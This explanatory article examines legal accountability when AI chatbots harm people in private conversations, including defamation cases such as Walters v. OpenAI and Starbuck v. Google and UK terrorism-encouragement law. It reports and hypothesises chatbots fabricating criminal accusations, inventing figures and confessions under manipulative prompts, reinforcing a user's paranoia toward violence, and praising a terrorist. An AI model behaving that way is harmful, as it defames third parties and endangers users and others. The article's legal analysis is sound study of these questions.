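# Accountability for harm in private conversations with AI chatbots

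## What is different about harm in a private chatbot conversation?

Accountability for harm means that whoever causes an injury has to answer for it, whether in court, to a regulator or before the public. Courts, regulators and journalists are used to harmful words that many people could read or hear, in a newspaper, on air or on social media. An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, instead produces *one-to-one output*, text generated for a single user in a single conversation, which that user usually reads alone. The company that runs the chatbot, the *provider*, keeps a *conversation log*, a stored record of what the user and the chatbot wrote, with technical data such as the time and the version of the system. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, contrasts social media, where behaviour is often public and leaves traces that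 outsiders can study, with general-purpose AI, which people use largely through "private, one-on-one interactions".

People often discuss serious subjects with chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

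In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner who needs someone to do her books asks a chatbot about a local accountant by name. The chatbot falsely answers that a court convicted the accountant of fraud some years ago. The baker believes it, hires another firm and tells nobody, so the accountant never learns why the expected call didn't come.

### How the answer comes about

The baker sees her question and the reply, but the language model behind the chatbot worked from much more text, beginning with instructions from the provider. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its documentation page *System prompts* that Claude's apps place such instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats.

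The model's input also includes the earlier conversation. If the baker spent the previous ten minutes complaining about a supplier who cheated her, those complaints are part of the input when she asks about the accountant. Stored memory may add material from weeks before. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it can use remembered details to word a web search. The user does not fully control what is stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system initiated far more of the memories than the user did. According to *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the chatbot searches a database of material about the user and inserts whatever matches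 into the prompt without showing the user.

Chance also affects what a chatbot writes. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different sentences. Engineers can make the model always take the most likely candidate, but the output still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum. The reply the baker reads may therefore depend, in a small way, on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

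A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, each 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. They did not log in, so the chatbots had no personal memory to draw on, and the repeats usually came within minutes of each other. Two answers to the same question listed a different first item 32% of the time. At most 0.062% of pairs, or about one in 1,600, matched word for word.

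Chatbots' answers to the same prompt vary more when people use their own accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical prompts into their accounts, and compared the results with those from the same models without memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without memory and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, users received all four possible answers, though the researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently. The models tested are now old.

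However, answers with different wording can have the same content. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, then did the same with five rephrasings of every question. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. That is good evidence of stability on a well-documented public topic but weaker evidence about an obscure accountant, and a score that compares whole answers would hardly change if a single sentence about a conviction were added or removed. So the baker may have seen a one-off error, or the chatbot may be giving much the same false account to everyone who asks, and it is very hard for an outsider to tell which.

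Outside testers have a further handicap because they often use the channel that providers offer to software developers (the API) instead of the public chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems and found that repeat runs agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface, which was also less accurate. The average gap is small, but it reached 18 points on one test of one model. Results can also vary within a single channel. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found that repeated answers to the same health question had only about 17 to 18% of their cited web pages in common. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, concludes that a personalised system has "a family of behaviors" rather than a single behaviour to test, and that evaluators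 who simulate users may miss serious harms. Cha's is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with its conclusions.

### Older ways of saying something harmful

The table sets the chatbot's answer beside four familiar forms of communication.

| | Who sees it | Who else can check it | Did others receive the same thing? | Who keeps a copy |
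|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | Any reader | Anyone who finds the issue | Yes, word for word | The publisher, libraries, readers |
| Social media post | Followers, often anyone | Anyone who can open it while it stays up | Yes | The platform, the poster, anyone who saves it |
| Private letter | The recipient | Whoever the recipient shows it to | Usually not | The recipient, sometimes the sender |
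| Phone call | The two speakers | Nobody, unless there is a recording | No | Usually nobody |
| One-to-one output | One user, sometimes the provider's staff | The provider, or whoever the user shows it to | Perhaps in substance, rarely word for word | The provider, and the user until deletion |

A chatbot's answer in a private conversation reaches one person, like a letter or a phone call. But someone who slanders an accountant over the phone knows what she said, while usually nobody at the chatbot's provider reads an answer before the user does. A chatbot also holds a vast number of these conversations, so the same mistake can reach many people, as it would in a newspaper, but without any of them knowing that others received it too.

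The chatbot's answer is also far better documented than a phone call. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that every provider in the study can have staff read consumer conversations, and that chats staff have reviewed can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. The study itself, Christakis (2026), *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every major provider now trains its models on consumer chats by default, and described the overall picture as "structural opacity" rather than abuse. The company that might have to pay for the harm holds the fullest copy of the conversation, whereas the best evidence of what a letter said is with its recipient.

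The user's own copy of the conversation contains less information. OpenAI tells users that the list of sources under a personalised answer may not show everything that shaped the answer, and that a shared link to a conversation leaves out the memory sources. Someone who received the baker's link could read the false sentence without learning what had helped to produce it.

### Four steps from harm to remedy

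To hold a provider accountable for such an answer, someone has to notice the harm, prove what the chatbot said, show that the provider breached a legal duty, and obtain a remedy. Legal sociologists have long known that most injuries never get past the early steps. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an injury becomes a dispute. A person recognises the injury (naming), holds someone responsible (blaming) and asks that party for redress (claiming), and the other side refuses. The paper calls an injury that has not yet been named an "unperceived injurious experience", and its example is people living downwind of a nuclear test site who have cancer and do not know it.

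The accountant can't tell a client lost this way from an ordinary slow month. The baker doesn't know to report the error either, because she thinks the chatbot saved her from hiring a crook. The provider has a log of her polite question and the chatbot's confident reply, but nothing in it marks the reply as false.

An AI error is more exposed in search results than in a private conversation. Google's AI-generated summaries often appear at the top of its results, where the people they describe can see them along with everyone else. The Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario over a summary that, he claimed, falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet, as The Canadian Press reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). Because he knew about the summary, he could take his complaint to court.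 He filed in February 2026, asked for $1.5 million and dropped the case on 29 July, according to Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

Suppose that a year later the baker happens to mention the story to a mutual friend, and the accountant hears about it. Now the accountant has to prove what the chatbot said. Asking it the same question would prove little, because the accountant's chatbot account has a different history and different memories from the baker's, the provider may have changed the model or its instructions since, and answers can vary by chance even when nothing else has changed. The new answer, accurate or false, would not show what the chatbot told the baker or whether she remembers it correctly. The proof is in the provider's log and in the baker's chat history, if she kept it and is willing to hand it over.

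The third step, breach of a legal duty, depends on which law the accountant invokes. Defamation law requires *publication*, which means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the one it is about, so a letter or phone call to a single person can qualify. Some other claims, including the American privacy claim for disclosing private facts, require *publicity*, which means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is practically certain to become public knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, draws this distinction and argues that chatbot answers meet the first definition. If so, the privacy of the conversation does little to weaken the accountant's defamation claim at this step, although the claim has other requirements to meet.

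Harm from a false statement is harder to measure and correct when the statement is made in a private conversation. A newspaper that wrongly reports a conviction can print a correction for roughly the same readers, and a court can estimate the harm from the paper's circulation. Suppose instead that a chatbot falsely tells a baker that an accountant has a conviction, and she hires someone else. The accountant can point to one lost client and perhaps a year's fees, but only the provider is in a position to find out whether five other people asked the same question and went elsewhere. Fixing the model protects the accountant the next time someone asks, but the baker will still believe in the conviction until somebody tells her otherwise.

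The order of the steps also matters for reform. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that measures that make it easier to go to court, such as waived fees and small claims courts, mostly help people who already know that someone has wronged them. Making lawsuits cheaper would not help an accountant who has never heard of the baker.

### Three kinds of injured people

The accountant is a person described in the chatbot's output. One-to-one outputs can also harm two other kinds of people, and each kind runs into an obstacle at a different stage of seeking accountability.

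The person a chatbot can most obviously harm is its user. Someone who follows wrong medical advice, or whom a chatbot encourages towards self-harm, could read the whole conversation. That makes the harm easier to prove, at least while the user is alive and the account exists. After a death, the family has to reconstruct a conversation it took no part in. Users may also not recognise the harm at first. An answer that flatters a user's worst idea may feel like help at the time, and Cha observes that people can come to see an exchange as harmful only later, as their understanding changes. Users who do recognise harm may get no help from the provider. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes interviews with users of companion chatbots, which people turn to for friendship or romance. A few had tried to report harmful experiences and had met with deflection, blame or silence,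 though so few accounts cannot show how common that is.

The third kind is a person whom the user goes on to harm. For example, a man suspects his neighbour of poisoning his dog, a chatbot agrees with him over several weeks, and he attacks her. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, she names the injury at once but blames only her attacker, because nothing about the attack points to a chatbot. If the provider shares responsibility, the evidence is in the attacker's account and in the log of a company she has never dealt with. The attacker may have deleted the conversation or may be defending himself against criminal charges.

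## Can a false statement shown to one user be defamation?

Under American law, a false statement shown to one user can be defamation, as long as that user is not the person it describes. An accountant could therefore sue over a chatbot's false answer about them that only one user saw. A court would also ask whether a reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, whether the provider was at fault, and what harm followed. The plaintiff in the best-known American case against a chatbot's provider lost on all three points.

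### What the plaintiff has to prove

The details differ between states. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, listed five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, meaning damaging to someone's reputation, and refer to the plaintiff. The defendant must have published it to a third party, who must understand its damaging character, and the plaintiff must have been injured. Many states presume the injury for some accusations, such as having committed a crime, under a rule known as defamation per se.

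The plaintiff also has to show fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. For a private person such as the accountant, negligence is usually enough. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that some claims on matters of private concern might succeed without any fault, though almost all states require negligence for those claims too.

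Publication is the easiest element for the accountant to prove. Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, takes the one-reader rule from section 577 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The section covers both intentional and negligent communication. "Negligent" here means careless about letting a statement reach a reader, not careless about whether it is true. If a visitor unexpectedly finds a note in someone's desk, the writer has not published it, but a writer who carelessly leaves the note in plain view has. A provider builds its chatbot to send answers to whoever asks, so it could hardly call the communication an accident.

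Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what other people post, will probably not protect a provider either. Volokh argues that the company's own program generates the defamatory words. In a review for Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, tort law scholar John Goldberg finds this argument persuasive.

### Where the number of readers matters

The accountant would have a weaker claim for false light, a privacy claim against someone who gives publicity to a false and highly offensive picture of a person. Publicity means reaching the public at large, and the baker is only one person. Volokh thinks that many separate conversations could add up to publicity even if the wording varied a little. People also read a web page one at a time, and the page is still public. American copyright law similarly treats a performance as public even when the audience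 receives it in different places at different times. The argument is plausible, but the accountant would need to know that many other people had received the same accusation, and so far knows only of the baker.

The number of readers also matters in English law. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Nataly Tedone, a reputation lawyer writing on the media law blog Inforrm, expects a claimant to struggle if only one person read the statement and did not believe it. Tedone adds that it is hard to tell how far an accusation has spread when a chatbot gives different users different answers.

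English judges can also stop a claim as an abuse of process when so little is at stake that a trial would not be worth its cost. The Court of Appeal did so in *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), where only five people in England had opened the document and three of them were on the claimant's side. The accountant has a stronger case, because the baker believed the answer and took her business elsewhere. But one lost client may not amount to serious harm, so an English accountant would be wise to look for other people who read the statement before suing.

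### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group on whose board he sat. In the suit, the foundation accused Washington state's attorney general of harassing it for its politics. Riehl already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

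Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's account of the case, describes Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link and asked for a summary of the linked document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not retrieve documents. After Riehl tried several more times, it summarised a lawsuit that did not exist, in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, was accused of embezzling its money. The real Walters was a radio host who acted as a media spokesman for the foundation, and he had no part in the real lawsuit. Within an hour and a half, Riehl knew that the accusation was false.

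Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claim before any evidence was exchanged, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* that, among other things, there had been no publication. Judge Tracie Cason refused in January 2024 without giving reasons, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey by the law firm Haynes Boone. Volokh, in *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, presumed that Cason agreed with much of Walters's argument, but an unexplained refusal is weak authority on any point of law.

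Cason ended the case on 19 May 2025 by granting summary judgment, which a judge can do without a trial when the undisputed facts favour one side. She gave three independent grounds, none of which was a lack of publication.

Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" (the order, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*), and he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period in which the foundation filed its suit. Riehl did not believe the accusation.

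On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

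Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, so Walters needed to prove actual malice as well. His lawyers cited the disclaimers as evidence against OpenAI and said it was "hard to imagine a case" in which a defendant showed more awareness of circulating false information, as quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. But OpenAI's knowledge that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false is very different from knowing that a particular sentence about Walters was false, or probably false.

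The court also found that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses, which rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law also bars punitive damages, which punish the defendant, unless the plaintiff has first asked for a correction, and Walters had not asked for one.

Goldman, a law professor, considers the lawsuit so weak that it offers only limited guidance for others. That seems right, and the accountant's case would differ from it in almost every way. The baker believed the answer and acted on it, and the accountant lost a client as a result.

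### How much does a disclaimer protect the provider?

OpenAI warned all its users that ChatGPT sometimes gets facts wrong, and ChatGPT also told Riehl that it could not read the document he was asking about. The baker would have seen only the general warning.

Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that a general notice that answers may be inaccurate does not defeat a libel claim. A newspaper can't report that a man abuses children and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Someone who repeats a slander is liable even if he adds that he doesn't believe it. Users who accept the company's terms can't sign away the rights of a third person described in an answer. Volokh accepts that labeling the answers as fiction might work, since fiction makes no claim of fact, but a company that sells a reliable assistant would be reluctant to do so.

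*Walters* is compatible with this view. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Beats the Charge* quotes Cason's reference to "clear warnings, contradictions, and other red flags" in the output itself, and a chatbot that confidently answers a short question about a local accountant may give no such signs. A court could follow Cason's reasoning and still find that the baker reasonably took the answer as fact. But other passages of the ruling rely on the general disclaimers, and Goldman observes that if those are enough by themselves, this kind of lawsuit will fail.

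Disclaimers may become less effective over time. Tedone points out that as people come to trust chatbots more, they will treat the answers as authoritative despite the small print. Riehl was using a 2023 chatbot that told him it could not go online. Someone who gets an answer with web links under it from a present-day chatbot has better reason to believe it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 and asked for $15 million. He listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October of that year. They included accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction and participation in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says the statements are all invented, and Google does not contend that any of them are true.

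On 24 July 2026 Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. A Delaware judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. For this request, Google also assumed that AI output can be defamatory. So Adams did not decide that anyone had defamed Starbuck, or even that a chatbot's provider can commit defamation.

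To show publication, Starbuck said that the statements had reached third parties, including his children and colleagues. He described two people who approached him in 2025, a woman who asked whether the assault allegations were true and another person who believed he had taken part in the riot. He also reported that Google's AI had generated an admission that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

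Google disputed that last figure. It argued that Starbuck spends most of his complaint asking the court to accept that the AI routinely gets the facts about him wrong, then asks the court to trust the AI's count. Adams answered that the AI need not be wrong every time. At this stage, Adams found it possible that the system tracks which users receive which information and had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into the answer.

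That follows from Delaware's low threshold, but the figure is poor evidence. The material a chatbot draws on would not normally include a count of what other users had read, and asking for a number can lead the model to supply a plausible one. The seven-digit figure looks like database output, but the AI may have made it up, as it did the ex-wife it attributed to Starbuck.

Starbuck also cited the chatbot's words as evidence of actual malice. He alleged that the AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google said that manipulative prompts had produced that answer. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Like the user count, the theory could fail at that stage because a model cannot reliably report why its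 developers built it as they did.

The record of Starbuck's complaints to Google looks stronger. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was spreading falsehoods about him, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she told him in writing that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. Starbuck's letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Google objected that the letters' contents were not before the court and that lawyers do not control the AI's output. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the right staff, and she left the matter for discovery.

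Google responded differently in public. A spokesman said in October 2025 that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But Google had folded Bard into Gemini in February 2024, a year and a half before the earliest statement on Starbuck's list. Some coverage of the ruling, such as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), also attributes the disputed statements to Bard.

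Google also relied on *Walters*, including in its argument about publication, although Cason had not decided that case on that ground. Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw, whereas Google's disclaimers were not yet part of the record. Delaware also does not require a plaintiff to show that readers believed the statement. On damages, Adams held that Starbuck's account of his fear of attack was enough for now, even under the law of Tennessee, where he lives and where courts do not presume harm. That might help the accountant, because distress and humiliation can support a claim in Tennessee without proof of lost fees.

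### AI answers that many people can see

A false statement in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, is easier to notice than one in a private chat, and it is easier to prove that it appeared. A business can look up its own name, see roughly what its customers see and keep a screenshot. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an overview that it says falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to be sent back to state court. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone described the case.

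A German court has gone further and held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google was contesting the decision in June 2026. The ruling would not automatically extend to private chats, since a court could treat a summary at the top of a search page much like a web page.

### Proving that somebody else read it

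A person who hears that a chatbot is spreading lies about them will naturally ask the chatbot. If the accountant does this and the answer includes the false conviction, it shows that the system can produce the accusation. But the answer is not publication, because only the accountant has read it. Volokh gives the example of calling someone a thief when no one else is present. The accusation can't damage the victim's reputation with people who never heard it.

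Adams recognised this difficulty in *Starbuck*, where she left open whether Starbuck was the only recipient of the 22 statements. The law at that stage required her to draw reasonable inferences in his favour, so she inferred that he was not. He will have to prove this at trial. His lawyer told the court that the two people who approached him would have to be named and questioned under oath, and conceded that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

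American courts presume that somebody read an article in a widely circulated periodical, according to a federal appeals decision that Adams cites. Plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that someone did. A chatbot also has an enormous number of users, but the company may have shown a given accusation only to the person who went looking for it.

Variation between users widens the gap. Different wording matters little if the accusation is the same, because "convicted of fraud" and "found guilty of defrauding clients" do the accountant equal harm. But someone must have read each separate accusation, and a user who read that Starbuck had stalked a woman may not have read that he had been at the Capitol. The figure of 2.8 million, even if accurate, counts people who received some falsehood about Starbuck. Adams had to infer that some of them had received the particular falsehoods Starbuck is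 suing over.

In *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, Volokh suggests that a subpoena for the provider's logs might identify other users who asked the same thing. He also notes that the user may repeat the false statement to others. In most states the original speaker is liable for foreseeable repetition, and the Restatement treats people's tendency to repeat discreditable stories about their neighbours as a reason to foresee it. If the user passes the statement on to a neighbour as a warning, the provider may be liable for the resulting harm.

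A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. Many American states allow only a year or two to sue for defamation, and England allows one year. Some American courts start that period later when the plaintiff had no way of discovering a hidden statement. Elsewhere, an accountant who hears of the baker's conversation after fourteen months could be too late to sue.

### Fault when no employee saw the text

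Malice and negligence are easier to prove when a person decided what to publish. A libelled politician can ask what the reporter knew and whether the editor ignored a warning. In a case against an organisation, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, but usually nobody on a chatbot provider's staff wrote or edited the answer.

Volokh compares AI companies to booksellers, who did not write their stock and have read little of it, but become liable for a defamatory book once they know, or have reason to know, what is in it. Property owners also become liable when they learn that someone has posted a defamatory notice on their premises. Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable, because they build the program that composes the words and can make defamatory output less likely.

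The accountant, as a private person, could sue for negligence instead, arguing that the company designed or operated the system carelessly. This is close to a claim over a defective product. *Walters* shows that such a suit might be expensive, because the accountant would need an expert to explain what a careful AI company does and how this one fell short. Goldman adds that OpenAI is so large that its practice more or less sets the industry's standard. A smaller company could therefore be liable for an error for which OpenAI would not be.

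### Liability after notice

Volokh avoids the search for a guilty employee by looking at what the company does after it is told of a falsehood. His example is a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot produced a false story of a federal crime, with invented quotations from the press. Nobody at the company could have known about R.R. when it designed the program. But suppose R.R. writes to say that the quotations don't exist, and that a news search and the absence of any court record support him. From then on, somebody at the company knows about the false story. If the company doesn't act fairly promptly and its program keeps repeating the story, Volokh would treat the company as publishing it with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity, which satisfies even the actual malice standard.

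Volokh also outlines what the company could do. Without retraining the model, it could keep a table of assertions that people have shown to be false and use a filter to check each answer against the table before the user sees it. The filter would sometimes block harmless mentions of R.R. and sometimes miss the accusation when it was worded differently, so he asks only for reasonable steps. He was writing when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and the task has probably become easier because current models are much better at judging whether two differently worded sentences make the same accusation.

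Volokh's proposed duty would not require an AI company to investigate who is right when a credible newspaper has reported an allegation and the person concerned disputes it. The proposal targets claims and quotations with no source at all. He answers the objection that checking reports of errors costs money by pointing out that newspapers already bear the same cost. A reporter who hears from the subject of a story that the central fact is wrong can't simply decline to look into it.

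*Starbuck* gives the idea some support, since Adams accepted that ignored letters could help prove actual malice. But it also shows a weakness, because Starbuck's list contains many different accusations, produced over nine weeks and involving several invented victims. A filter for the falsehoods in his first letter might have missed most of the later ones. A company in that position may have to check everything its system writes about the person or have the system refuse to discuss him. Refusing would also suppress true information about a public figure.

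Goldberg agrees that a jury could probably find actual malice in a company that ignored compelling evidence of an error it was able to fix. His doubts are about how claims would fare in practice, and he gives two examples. A woman who loses a job because an employer asked a chatbot about her and believed the answer has a strong claim. In the second example, a man learns from a friend that a certain question makes the chatbot defame him, but he does not know whether any neighbour or colleague has asked it. He will struggle to prove that the output harmed him, and a prominent disclaimer may make judges more sceptical still. Goldberg also mentions a preliminary draft of the next Restatement, under which some plaintiffs without specific evidence of harm to their reputation would receive only nominal (token) damages.

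The accountant's case resembles the rejected job applicant's, because one reader believed the answer and acted on it. The claim is good but small, worth perhaps a year's bookkeeping fees against the cost of suing a technology company. Before the baker talked, the accountant was in a worse position than either of Goldberg's examples, because people can't send notice of a falsehood they have never heard of.

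Volokh has considered whether liability on this scale might crush AI companies or make their products less useful. Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to worry about too little liability. He recalls that Congress passed section 230 after only a hint that internet companies might be liable for their users' words, and he expects a few large verdicts against AI companies to prompt a similar campaign for protection.

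### Correction when nobody knows who read it

Georgia's rule on punitive damages assumes that the publisher has somewhere to print a correction, which a chatbot does not. Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal would not get a correction to the baker either, because it does not require the company to contact anyone who has already received the answer.

The provider may be able to do more than a newspaper could. It could search its logs for conversations that mention the accountant, find those that contain the false claim of a conviction, and send those users a correction. This would be better for the accountant than a notice on page two, because it would reach the people who read the accusation and hardly anyone else. But it would also mean searching many private conversations for a named person, at the request of someone who took no part in them.

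## Do laws against incitement reach encouragement given to one person?

Most laws against encouraging crime cover words meant for one listener. Someone who asks a friend to commit a murder breaks the law in Britain and the United States even if nobody else hears the request. The British offence of encouraging terrorism is an exception because it requires an audience drawn from the public. For chatbots, the lack of such an audience usually matters less than the fact that no person composes the reply, because these crimes depend on what somebody intended or knowingly risked.

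### An offence that needs an audience

Parliament created the offence in section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, after the London transport bombings of 2005, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the gunman who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the chatbot replies that the gunman was a hero whose example others should follow.

The reply is a statement, since the Act covers communications of any description. It probably also meets the content requirement, which is that a reasonable person must be likely to understand the statement as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. Praise for an attack counts if people could reasonably infer that they should copy it. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, gives the example of someone who circulates the Christchurch killer's picture online and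 calls him a hero. Context matters, so the same words might not qualify in a draft of a crime novel. Prosecutors don't have to show that the statement encouraged anyone.

The difficulty is showing that the company published the statement. Under the Act, a company can publish a statement by providing an electronic service through which the public have access to it. Only one man has access to this reply, although the public have access to the chatbot. A prosecutor could argue that the company serves any stranger who signs up, and that anyone who asked a similar question might have received similar praise. In *R v Sheppard* (2010), a case about racially inflammatory material, the Court of Appeal held that generally accessible material counts as published without proof that anybody read it. But that material already existed and any visitor could open it, whereas the chatbot's reply didn't exist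 until the man asked his question. A court would have to read the definition very broadly to treat the reply as something the public could access.

The prosecutor would have a better argument if somebody built a chatbot character to promote terrorism and opened it to everyone. If the character greets every visitor with the same call to violence, the greeting is much like text on a web page, but each later reply is written to a single user.

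The accused must also have intended the statement to encourage members of the public, or have been reckless about whether it would. A person accused of recklessness has a defence if the statement clearly did not express his views or have his endorsement. A chatbot's provider would presumably rely on that defence and point to its terms of service. Hall knows of no reported case in which anyone has used the defence.

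### Where public communication ends

Hall has also studied the boundary between public and private with Stuart Macdonald, a law professor at Swansea University. Their *Publicising Terrorism in Private* describes how the terrorist group Islamic State releases new propaganda in private channels on the messaging app Telegram. A newcomer needs an invitation link, and finding one takes patience and expertise. Supporters then copy the material to file-sharing sites and post the links where anyone can find them.

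Prosecutors have been reluctant to bring cases about closed groups. During debate on the 2006 Act, the minister Baroness Scotland told the House of Lords that the offence was "not directed at private conversations". Macdonald and Hall object that the definition does not contain the word "private". In their view, the only question is whether somebody published the statement to the public or a section of it, and a secretive channel full of anonymous sympathisers can be a section of the public. Its secrecy protects the first stage of a process that ends in wide distribution. They cite a prosecution over messages in a closed WhatsApp group of 22 people, where the court must have regarded the members as part of the public.

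This argument brings many closed groups within section 1, but it doesn't extend to an ordinary chatbot conversation. Members of a Telegram channel all receive the same message, and the sender hopes they will pass it on. The man asking about Christchurch is alone in his conversation, and nobody arranged it to spread the reply. If he posts the reply online, he is the one who publishes it.

The offence in section 2 of the same Act does cover private dissemination of terrorist publications. According to Macdonald and Hall, prosecutors generally use it for existing documents, such as Islamic State's magazine, and use section 1 for a speaker's own words. They add that the two offences may overlap. A chatbot that reproduced a banned magazine would come closer to section 2 than one that wrote new praise for an attack.

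The powers of Ofcom, the communications regulator, also depend on whether content is public or private. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Terrorism Content Notice, which orders a service where users share content to use approved technology to find terrorism content and take it down swiftly. These notices apply only to content that users communicate publicly. Ofcom can order scanning of private communications only for child sexual abuse material.

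To decide whether a communication is public, Ofcom must consider how many people in the UK can access it through the service, what restricts their access, and how easily users can forward it. Only one person can open a chatbot's reply, which strongly suggests it is private, although that person can copy it in seconds. Macdonald and Hall note that ease of forwarding could make a communication count as public even if the sender chose its recipients carefully, because most content is now easy to share.

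Even if Ofcom decided that the reply was public, the audience requirement would still apply. The Online Safety Act defines terrorism content as content that amounts to one of a list of offences, which includes the section 1 offence. If nobody published the reply within the meaning of section 1, it is not terrorism content on that ground, and a notice cannot cover it. Parliament had some reason for caution here, because a notice can lead a company to inspect what every user of a service posts, while a prosecution concerns one person's statement.

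### Hall's test and his proposed offence

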